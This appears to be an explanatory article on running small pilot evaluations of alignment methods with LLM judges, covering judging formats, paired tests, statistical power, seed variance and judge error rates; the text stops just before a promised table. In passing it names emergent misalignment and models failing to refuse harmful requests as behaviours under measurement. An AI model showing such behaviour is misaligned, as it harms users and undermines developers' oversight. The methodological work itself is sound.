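# Small pilot evaluations of alignment methods with LLM judges: judge bias, statistical power and reporting

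## How a small pilot with an LLM judge works

An alignment method is a training or prompting procedure that developers use to make a language model behave as they intend. One such method, preference tuning, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred; *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simple version. Anthropic has written a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to hold, and Claude uses that document to produce training conversations and rank possible responses. In alignment midtraining, developers continue a model's basic training on large volumes of documents about the rules or motives it should follow, generally before it learns to act as a chat assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on this method.

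A team with a new alignment method usually wants some sign that it works before paying for a large study. A pilot is a small first study, with roughly 20 to a few hundred prompts, that can provide this. Running the prompts is easy, but grading the answers is harder because most behaviours that alignment researchers care about show up in open-ended text. There is no answer key for a reply to someone asking about illegal drugs, and two very different replies may both be fine. Older automatic metrics are little use here because they count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Humans can grade these replies, but RAND, a US research organisation, lists the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the main constraint on evaluating models at scale.

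To save on human grading, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. The savings can determine whether a study is feasible. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) covers more than 1,000 trained models with 12 prompts for each persona under study, or over 12,000 answers even at one answer per prompt. Its judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and cost was a stated reason for the choice.

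### Where LLM judging came from

Researchers were already asking GPT-4 to compare chatbots in early 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and named it "LLM-as-a-judge". They built two sources of human verdicts to compare with the LLM's. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month.

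On MT-Bench, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of the comparisons where neither called a tie, and two human experts picked the same winner in 81%. With ties included, the figures for the first turn of each conversation drop to 66% and 63%. These results did a lot to make LLM judging respectable, but they come from a setting that differs from an alignment pilot. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart, and two versions of one model, before and after some extra training, may well be close. The study was also about helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues wrote that it "largely neglects safety", and they expected that a reworded judge prompt would extend the approach to honesty and harmlessness, but they did not test this.

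### Running a pilot

A small pilot starts with a description of one behaviour, narrow enough that two readers of a transcript could agree on whether it occurred. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates the whole process. The researcher gives the tool a written description of a behaviour such as "delusional sycophancy", with example transcripts if there are any, and a model expands this into an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.

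Researchers next write prompts by hand, take them from a published set, or have a model generate them. Who or what writes the prompts affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political test questions, GPT-5 produced largely neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democratic side than any other model's. Prompt sets in this field are often very small. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts or completions for most of its tests but only 44 for emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training), because the available evaluation set has no more.

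The team then needs a model trained with the alignment method and a comparison model, which can be the starting model or one trained with a rival method. A good comparison model has had the same training except for the ingredient being tested. Baines and colleagues gave their control models the same amount of extra training text, but on unrelated subjects, so that extra training alone could not explain a difference.

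Both models now answer the prompts. A language model chooses its words partly at random (a setting called temperature controls how much), so the same prompt can get a good answer once and a poor one the next time. Some teams therefore collect many answers per prompt. The main alignment test in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) takes 100 answers to each of eight prompts. Those 800 answers still cover only eight prompts, and the study adds a second test with 48 others.

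Researchers give the judge written instructions for rating each answer. In that same study, which took its instructions from earlier work by Betley and colleagues, the judge reads that another model may be harmful to humans, sees the question and the answer, and gives a number from 0 ("totally misaligned") to 100 ("totally aligned"). It can instead reply with one of two labels, one for clear refusals and one for answers that consist of unrelated computer code. Researchers have to decide how to count these labels in an average, and a method that makes a model refuse more often will look better or worse depending on that decision.

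The wording of the judge's prompt can change which method wins. In an early example, *Direct Preference Optimization* used GPT-4 to compare summaries from its new method with summaries from PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. The new method won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred the new method 58% of the time.

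Last, the researchers choose how to turn the verdicts into one figure per model. Bloom's judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. If a model's transcripts all moved from 3 to 6, that share would stay the same, while the average score, which Bloom can also compute, would rise from 3 to 6.

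Gupta and colleagues recommend running the early steps on a small local batch, reading the transcripts and revising before any large run. They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand to see which judge models' scores tracked their own. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), one judge scored 240 completions per model, and a second judge from a different developer rescored a sample of 100 as a check. This kind of check can show that the scores don't depend on one judge's quirks, but not that human readers would agree with either judge.

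### Three judging formats

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* advises developers to build evaluations around narrow tasks, such as comparing, classifying or scoring against specific criteria, on the grounds that language models are better at distinguishing between options. Most pilots use one of three formats of this kind, and each measures something different.

In the pass/fail format, the judge sees one answer and decides whether it is acceptable, using either a single question or a checklist. The pass rate is the share of a model's answers that pass. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), the judge answers a series of yes/no checks, and an output passes only if every answer is yes. The judge never sees different versions of the same output together, and the versions have opaque labels, so that it judges each one on its own. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation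 of Large Language Models* (2026), checklists of this kind have become more popular partly because every prompt can have its own criteria. A pass rate doesn't distinguish an answer that barely passes from an excellent one.

In rubric scoring, the judge rates a single answer on a scale, say 1 to 10, with a written description of what the numbers mean, and the researchers compare averages. The scores show how much better one answer is rated than another, but no external standard fixes the scale. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparative verdicts if the judge model changes, and that single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between two answers.

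In head-to-head, or pairwise, judging, the judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a case where pairwise judgements recovered the known order of quality almost perfectly and rubric scores barely did. It also notes that pairwise judges favour answers for their position and length, a problem left for later experiments. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that pairwise judging is of limited use when no second answer exists or when the researcher needs a finer scale.

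Ties need careful handling in this format. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model rewrites sensitive prompts to bring out the legitimate need behind them, answers again, and then trains on the improved answers. In one test of the rewriting step alone, the new answers won 54.0% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 37.2%, with the rest tied. Excluding the ties raises the win rate to 59%. On harmlessness, the judge called a tie in more than 90% of comparisons for every model. This is reasonable evidence that the rewriting left safety about the same, but it doesn't show whether the original answers were safe, since two equally dangerous answers also tie. Manoranjan and colleagues ran separate tests of absolute safety to check that.

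### An example with 100 prompts

Take an invented pilot of two alignment methods, A and B. The team trains one model with each method, and both models answer the same 100 prompts, once each. An LLM judge marks every answer pass or fail. The prompts divide like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 54 | 8 |
| A fails | 17 | 21 |

Method A passes on 54 + 8 prompts and scores 62%. Method B passes on 54 + 17 and scores 71%, so B leads by 9 percentage points.

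Because both models answered the same prompts, this is a paired design, and the team can calculate the difference in scores on each prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence of a difference in ability. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra answers, provided the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

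In the example, the methods got the same verdict on 75 prompts, so the whole gap comes from the other 25, the discordant prompts, where B won 17 and A won 8. A write-up that gave only "62% against 71%" would leave out these counts, and readers couldn't work them out, because those percentages are compatible with as few as 9 discordant prompts or as many as 67.

### What the nine points might be evidence of

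An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The team wants to use the 9-point gap to estimate something broader than this judge's opinion of these 200 answers, which a simple count already gives. There are at least three possible estimands, and they need different evidence.

One quantity the pilot can estimate is the gap between A and B on new prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed set but not across the wider population. For A and B, the wider quantity is the difference in pass rates over all the prompts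 the team might equally well have written. The 100 actual prompts are one sample from that pool, and each answer is one sample from what its model might have written. How far the measured gap could be from the wider one is a matter of sample size and statistical power.

The team may also want to know whether people would see the gap. The estimand is then the difference between the pass rates that human raters would give, and collecting more judge verdicts is not enough to determine it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* explains why by separating two kinds of error. Sampling error shrinks as the number of graded answers grows, but judge error, the mismatch between what the judge and people count as aligned, does not.

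Sensitivity and specificity measure that mismatch for a pass/fail judge. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, with human raters deciding which answers are good or bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a judge that passes everything. It has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it reports a 100% pass rate for any model. Real judges are less extreme, but their errors can still distort a comparison in ways that the pass rate alone doesn't reveal.

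Many papers give a single agreement figure, often Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each pass 70% of answers. If both ignored the content, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. Human raters don't reach a kappa of 1 with each other either. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators repeated the judge's work on 100 paired cases. Their kappas with the judge on pass/fail items were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 among themselves, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Sensitivity and specificity are still needed to distinguish good answers that the judge failed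 from bad ones that it passed, because kappa combines the two kinds of error.

The remaining candidate is the method itself. The pilot compared one model trained with A and one trained with B, but repeating either training run with a different random seed would have produced a somewhat different model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows this by training five models from each recipe. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. To draw conclusions about method B in general, a team would have to estimate its average over many runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) partly does this, with four or five reinforcement-learning runs per condition. It plots each run as a dot and uses error bars to show the spread across runs.

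## How many prompts and training runs a comparison needs

Method B beat method A by 9 points in the example pilot, but some or all of that gap could be luck. We assume for now that the judge is never wrong, so luck can come only from the prompts, the sampled answers and the training runs.

### Testing a split of 17 to 8

If A and B were equally good, each of the 25 discordant prompts would be as likely to go to one as to the other. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 8, in either direction, would be 0.108. This is the p-value of the exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired pass/fail data. A difference is usually called statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so the 9-point gap narrowly falls short. If one more of the 25 prompts had gone to B instead of A, the split would have been 18 to 7 and the p-value 0.043.

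The exact test is a little too strict, because counts come in whole numbers and no cutoff gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value here to about 0.08. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated thousands of small evaluations to check which tests and intervals are reliable, and recommends mid-p for comparing two sets of pass/fail results. On samples from real benchmarks, mid-p detected true differences 33.5% of the time, against 29.0% for the exact test, with an average false-positive rate of only 3.2%. In the worst single scenario that rate reached 8.7%. Some of the excess over 5% is probably simulation noise, since the exact test also peaked at 6.3% even though its rate can't exceed 5% in theory.

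A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value, because it shows which true gaps are compatible with the data. For paired pass/fail results Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary prompt to each side's wins:

B's share of wins = (17 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.176

A's share of wins = (8 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.088

standard error = √[(0.176 + 0.088 − 0.088²) / 102] = 0.050

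95% interval = (0.176 − 0.088) ± 1.96 × 0.050 = −0.01 to +0.19

So B could be anywhere from 1 point worse than A to 19 points better. Ignoring the pairing would widen the range, from 4 points worse to 22 points better.

### How many prompts

To plan a pilot, a team has to do this calculation in reverse, starting from the gap it wants to detect and solving for the number of prompts. Each prompt scores +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 otherwise. If δ is the true gap (B's pass rate minus A's) and ψ is the share of discordant prompts (those that only one of them passes), the average score is δ and the average squared score is ψ, so the variance of the score is ψ − δ². Over n prompts, the measured gap has a standard error of √[(ψ − δ²)/n], or √(ψ/n) if there is no true gap.

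For a 5% false-positive rate, the measured gap has to exceed 1.96√(ψ/n). For 80% power, the true gap has to lie 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. Putting the two conditions together:

δ = 1.96√(ψ/n) + 0.84√[(ψ − δ²)/n]

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

With 25% of prompts discordant, as in the example, the formula gives these figures:

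| True gap | Prompts for 80% power | Power with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 85 | 86% |
| 9 points | about 240 | 44% |
| 5 points | about 780 | 17% |
| 3 points | about 2,200 | 9% |

So even if B really is 9 points better, a pilot of 100 prompts will miss the difference more often than not. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. An unpaired design, with a separate set of prompts for each method, would need about 430 prompts per method to detect a 9-point difference.

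The number of prompts needed also depends heavily on ψ, the share of prompts that are discordant. Detecting a 9-point gap would take about 95 prompts if 10% were discordant and about 480 if half were. Two models that start from the same checkpoint and differ by a little training may agree on most prompts, so a team that knows its discordance rate from earlier work could need far fewer prompts than a generic table lists.

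*Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives a version of the formula that works for any kind of score. In its worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so the paper suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 where its own inputs give 1/12, and the corrected answer is about 730 questions. Even by the corrected figure, most pilots are too small to detect a gap of a few points.

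### Why significant results from small pilots are too large

With 100 prompts and 25% discordance, a measured gap must be at least about 10 points to be significant, whatever the true gap is. If B's true lead is 5 points, any pilot that finds B significantly better overstates that lead at least twofold, and the average lead measured in such pilots would be about 12 points. If the true lead is 9 points, the average would be about 13.

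The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called this a type M error, with M for magnitude. They called a significant result with the wrong sign a type S error. Type S errors are rare when the true gap is 5 points, but if B were better by 1 point, more than a quarter of the significant results would favour A. The exaggeration is much smaller in larger studies. With 240 prompts and a true gap of 9 points, the average significant result is about 10 points.

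The exaggeration does the most harm when a team uses its pilot to plan the next study. Suppose the true gap is 5 points, but the pilot happens to measure 12. The sample-size formula gives 134 prompts for a 12-point gap, but a study of that size has only 21% power to detect a 5-point gap. The follow-up will probably find no significant difference, and the team may wrongly conclude that the method has stopped working. It is safer to plan around the smallest gap that would matter in practice and to take only the discordance rate from the pilot.

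### Intervals for small sets of prompts

Most published error bars come from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. The interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This works well for the example pilot, where it gives nearly the same range as Bonett-Price, but it can be badly wrong with 20 prompts. A model that passes 19 of 20 gets an interval from 85% to 105%, and a model that passes all 20 gets an interval of zero width at 100%.

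In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known true pass rates, and counted how often different intervals contained the true rate. The standard 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller sets. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval remained reliable even on small sets. For a model that passes 19 questions out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

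The Bayesian approach also gives the probability that one method is better than the other, which is what most readers want to know. A simple version for the example assumes at the start that every possible share of B wins among the discordant prompts is equally likely, and it gives a 96% probability that B is better. That seems much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.11, though both come from the same data. Part of the reason is the starting assumption, which treats B winning nearly all the discordant prompts as just as plausible as B winning half. Most new alignment methods differ only modestly from their rivals, and a starting assumption that reflects this would give a lower probability.

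Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired comparisons too. Arawjo disagrees on this point, and found that the lowest coverage in any synthetic scenario was 91.7% for Bonett-Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. Bonett-Price was also more conservative, detecting true differences 20% of the time, compared with 24% for the Bayesian interval. For a pilot of about 100 prompts, the choice between them makes little difference.

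Whether to use a bootstrap matters more. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and takes the spread of their averages as the uncertainty. It can only redraw results that are already in the sample, so if the sample contains no failures, none of the new samples will either. In Arawjo's synthetic tests on paired pass/fail data, which include some deliberately lopsided cases, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On samples from real benchmarks, the figures were 83% and 95.5%. Arawjo advises against using any bootstrap interval below 100 items. Given these results, that advice is well founded for a set of 20 but may be too strict for a fairly balanced set of 90.

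### Rare failures

Alignment researchers often care about behaviour that should almost never happen, and seeing no failures in 100 prompts is weak evidence that a behaviour is that rare. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 is (1 − p)^100. This is about 5% when p is 3%, so a model with no failures in 100 prompts could still have a 3% failure rate. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 prompts therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without one.

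Comparing two methods on a rare failure is even harder. If A fails on three prompts and B on none, the exact p-value is 0.25. If B never fails, A must fail on at least six prompts for the exact test to give a significant result. Many teams choose prompts that provoke the failure more often, but the study then measures the failure rate on those prompts, not in ordinary use.

Collecting more answers to each prompt does not make up for having few prompts. A model that answers eight prompts well every time could still answer badly on as many as 31% of prompts in general.

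### Comparing several methods

Pilots often compare more than two candidates, and the winner then owes its place partly to luck. Arawjo demonstrates this with real data and no LLM judge, so that sampling error is the only problem. Eight prompts told a small model, gemma3:1b, how to sort customer-support tickets into categories. Arawjo ran all eight on 120 tickets with known answers, then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random, as if a developer had only those. In 43% of draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best on the full 120. The top score on 20 items is clearly a poor guide to the ranking, although the 43% figure doesn't measure how much worse the chosen prompt was, and a developer loses little by picking the second-best of two near-equals.

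Checking by eye whether error bars overlap doesn't help the developer much. Bars of one standard error were separate in only 0.1% of draws, so this check would almost never have singled out a prompt. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the differences between prompts were too narrow and contained the true difference in only 88% of draws.

Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a false positive. To keep the chance of any false positive among m comparisons at 5%, the Šidák correction tests each one at a level of 1 − 0.95^(1/m), which is 0.18% for 28 comparisons. When Arawjo applied the correction to the bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 still missed the true difference in about 90% of draws. With Bonett-Price intervals and the same correction, this happened in 0.6% of draws. The Bonett-Price intervals were so wide that, with 20 tickets, they ruled out even the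 worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets, they did so in 97%. This exercise treats the 120 tickets as the whole population, so a sample of 80 probably looks better than it would if the tickets came from an unlimited supply.

In the alignment example, correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of prompts needed to detect a 9-point gap from about 240 to about 320 with three methods and three comparisons. With eight methods, it rises to about 480. If a team wants corrected p-values, Arawjo suggests Shaffer's procedure for fewer than 30 items and usually the Romano-Wolf procedure for larger sets. Romano-Wolf gains power by accounting for how comparisons on the same prompts tend to rise and fall together.

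Picking the best of several methods tends to inflate the winner's score, and a correction for multiple tests doesn't fix this. If eight equally good methods each have a true pass rate of 65%, and their results on 100 prompts are about as correlated as those of A and B, the best of the eight will score about 70% on average. Retesting the winner on fresh prompts would remove this bias. The same bias arises when a team tries several checkpoints, system prompts or categories of behaviour and then reports the one where its method did best. Naming one main comparison before looking at the results avoids most of the problem.

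### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations all assume that the prompts are independent draws from a wider pool. Many prompt sets don't meet this assumption, because it is easy to write a few scenarios and have a language model produce variations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* built its set of 240 prompts partly in this way, using a model to expand human-written seeds and people to filter the results.

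If a method does well on one variant of a scenario, it will probably do well on the others, and each extra variant then adds little. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same scenario. If the 100 prompts in the example were ten variants of each of ten scenarios, with a ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The pilot would then be about as informative as one with 36 unrelated prompts.

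Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how sharing templates between maths problems affects the precision of scores. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, which is very high, while for programming tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.04. The correlation between variants of an alignment scenario could lie anywhere between these values. A paired comparison depends instead on how the differences between the methods correlate across variants, and this correlation may be lower because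 difficulty that affects both methods cancels out.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the error bars according to how strongly results within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. The method works best with many groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small sets. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resampled whole templates, and it did little better. With ten templates, its intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. Qiu then estimated ρ from earlier data and widened the ordinary interval to match, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. For a team with no earlier data, it is simpler to write more scenarios and fewer variants of each.

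Sample-size formulas don't help if someone picks the prompts because of their results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* notes that the best-known figure from the first study of emergent misalignment, 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### More answers per prompt

Part of the discordance between two methods comes from chance in sampling a single answer per prompt. Averaging K answers per prompt reduces that part. With n prompts, the variance of the measured gap becomes (P + S/K)/n, where P is the variance from real differences between prompts and S is the variance from answer sampling.

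The gain depends on the size of S. In an illustration from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, prompts range evenly from ones the model always fails to ones it always passes, and answer sampling makes up two-thirds of the variance of a single-answer score. If it made up the same share of the variance for the gap between A and B, five answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts needed for a 9-point gap from about 240 to about 110. Each model would then have to produce 550 answers instead of 240, which is worthwhile if prompts are hard to write and answers are easy to generate. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the team would need nearly 80 prompts.

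Setting the temperature to zero also removes most of the randomness, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing it for that reason because it changes the model's behaviour. A prompt that the model passes 60% of the time can become one that it always passes. In one of the paper's examples, with true/false questions, this triples the variance between prompts, which resampling cannot reduce.

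A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer, though this variation is often small. In a check for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of answers the same score when it graded them again. Averaging repeated grades reduces this variation but doesn't correct consistent judge errors.

### Why one run per method compares two models

More prompts, answers and verdicts only sharpen the comparison of two particular models. A claim about the methods also has to allow for the spread between training runs. Suppose the true pass rate of models trained with one method varies from run to run with a standard deviation of τ. With one run per method, the measured gap has this variance:

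2τ² + (ψ − δ²)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If τ is 3 points, the 95% interval for the difference between methods A and B runs from about −4 to +22, compared with −1 to +19 when it accounts only for prompts. Even with 10,000 prompts, the interval would extend more than 8 points on either side of the measured difference.

The τ of 3 points is invented but plausible. In the most variable setting of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, harmfulness scores from five seeds spanned 9 points, the same as B's lead over A. That range is consistent with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, though some of it comes from chance in answer sampling. The paper's main result held despite this variation, as fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case. Temperature had a smaller effect. Higher temperatures made the Llama models more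 harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one model could have concluded the opposite.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of variation on a larger scale in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small base models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They measured how often each of the 150 resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests. The order of the safety-training examples accounted for 19% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the pretraining data for 49%. These shares are rough, and the interval for example order runs from 11% to 37%. They suggest that a method's advantage on one base model may not carry over fully to another, even one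 pretrained on the same data.

Other measurements of the variation between training runs, from 2025 and 2026, differ widely. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with three seeds each and scored them for human-like cognitive biases. Some seeds gave scores near zero and others much higher ones, and the bias scores varied somewhat more than scores on a general knowledge test. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds for Direct Preference Optimization was 0.6 points of accuracy on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points on one with 3 billion. On the smaller model, some other methods varied by more than 1.7 points and one by only 0.2. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training variance was roughly twice the sampling variance in its experiments. It uses repeated runs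 of an unchanged recipe as the baseline for every comparison, because their spread shows how much results differ when nothing has changed.

Whether an effect appears can depend on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment with two seeds each. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three more with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the misaligned shift on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points with one seed (not significant) and 2.06 with the other (significant). Such disagreements can also come from low statistical power rather than training. A test with 44% power, run twice on the same model, will give conflicting results about significance nearly half the time.

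### How many runs

The same reasoning gives the number of runs. If the spread between runs, τ, is 3 points and prompts are unlimited, 80% power requires about two runs per method to detect a 9-point gap and about six to detect a 5-point gap. These figures assume that the team already knows τ. If it has to estimate τ from the same two runs per method, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.3, and the observed gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be significant.

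A handful of runs gives a poor estimate of τ. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech-recognition models, used six runs to estimate how many seeds a fair comparison needs, and notes that the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. One estimate was 94 seeds, which it describes as "more than anyone will train". It also says that when each system has only one run, the difference should exceed 2.77τ before it is treated as more than seed noise. If τ is 3 points, the threshold is 8.3 points, which B's lead would only just exceed, even without allowing for the choice of prompts.

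A few runs can be informative when the results are consistent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports gains of 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points from a new preference-tuning method across three training seeds. A 95% interval for the average gain, based on those three numbers, runs from about 1.4 to 4.7 points. The paper separately lists the seed its developers used while designing the method, which is good practice because they may have made choices that happened to suit that seed.

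Many alignment teams can't afford to retrain their models. Manoranjan and colleagues couldn't retrain all seven of theirs, so they kept the trained models fixed and drew five new sets of answers from two of them. Win rates moved by a few points, much less than the gaps they reported. This rules out answer sampling as the cause of those gaps but, as they acknowledge, doesn't replace retraining.

Teams that retrain should check that changing the seed changes the training run. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, three runs of Direct Preference Optimization with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%, because the code never passed the seed to the data shuffler. The runs were identical, and without the check their agreement could have been mistaken for stability.

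Several separate training runs per method still compare the methods only at the settings the team chose. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) tested a range of preference-tuning methods in a common set-up and tuned each one. Previously reported advantages often disappeared, and every method did about as well as Direct Preference Optimization or worse. If the team in the example had spent a week tuning B but run A with its default settings, the difference between their results would reflect the extra tuning as well as the method, even with ten seeds of each.

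## What judge errors do to a comparison

The sample sizes so far are for a judge that never makes mistakes. Real judges fail some good answers and pass some bad ones, and neither kind of mistake averages out as the pilot grows.

### From the true pass rate to the judged one

Let θ be a model's true pass rate, meaning the share of its answers that human raters would pass. The judge's passes come partly from these good answers, which it passes at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The rest come from the bad answers, a share of 1 − θ, which it wrongly passes at a rate of 1 − specificity. The expected judged pass rate, p, is the sum of the two:

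p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If people would pass 60 of a model's 100 answers, the judge will on average pass 54 of those and 12 of the other 40, for a judged pass rate of 66%. Lee and colleagues use the same two rates as an illustration and point out that such a judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above it. At 75%, the two kinds of error are equally common and cancel out.

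### Equal error rates shrink the gap

If the judge has the same error rates for both methods, subtracting A's formula from B's gives:

judged gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 0.6 for this judge, so a measured gap of 9 points corresponds to a true gap of 15 points. A's judged score of 62% corresponds to a true pass rate of 53.3%, and B's 71% corresponds to 68.3%. The judge's errors raise both scores, but they raise A's more because A has more bad answers that the judge can pass by mistake.

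Shrinkage leaves the better method ahead on average, but it raises the number of prompts needed to detect the lead. Suppose B's true lead is 9 points and people would divide the prompts exactly as the example's table does. With a perfect judge, 80% power would take about 240 prompts. With this judge, the expected gap is only 5.4 points, which takes about 670 prompts if a quarter of them are still discordant. If the judge's mistakes on the two answers to a prompt are independent, they also raise the discordant share to about 35%, and the number of prompts needed rises to about 940.

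The shrinkage can be larger than expected from a judge's overall J. Li (2026) shows in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that it depends on the judge's J on the prompts where the two methods truly differ, which may well be the borderline cases that are hardest to grade.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a judge by its J, or by the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 answers violate a safety rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable answers, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a slightly higher Cohen's kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but it would preserve only 49% of a true gap between two models, compared with 61% for the first.

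That argument leaves out noise. The first judge's extra false alarms make its pass rates more variable, so at this violation rate the two judges would detect a small difference about equally often. J is still a better guide than raw accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, Collot and colleagues found that choosing by J identified the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by accuracy. They assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model.

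### Unequal error rates can create a gap

The same scores of 62% and 71% could come from two equally good methods. Suppose people would pass 53.3% of the answers from each, and the judge passes 90% of the good answers from each. It passes 30% of A's bad answers, as before, but 49% of B's, perhaps because B's bad answers are more polished. The table gives the expected counts per 100 answers for A and for both accounts of B:

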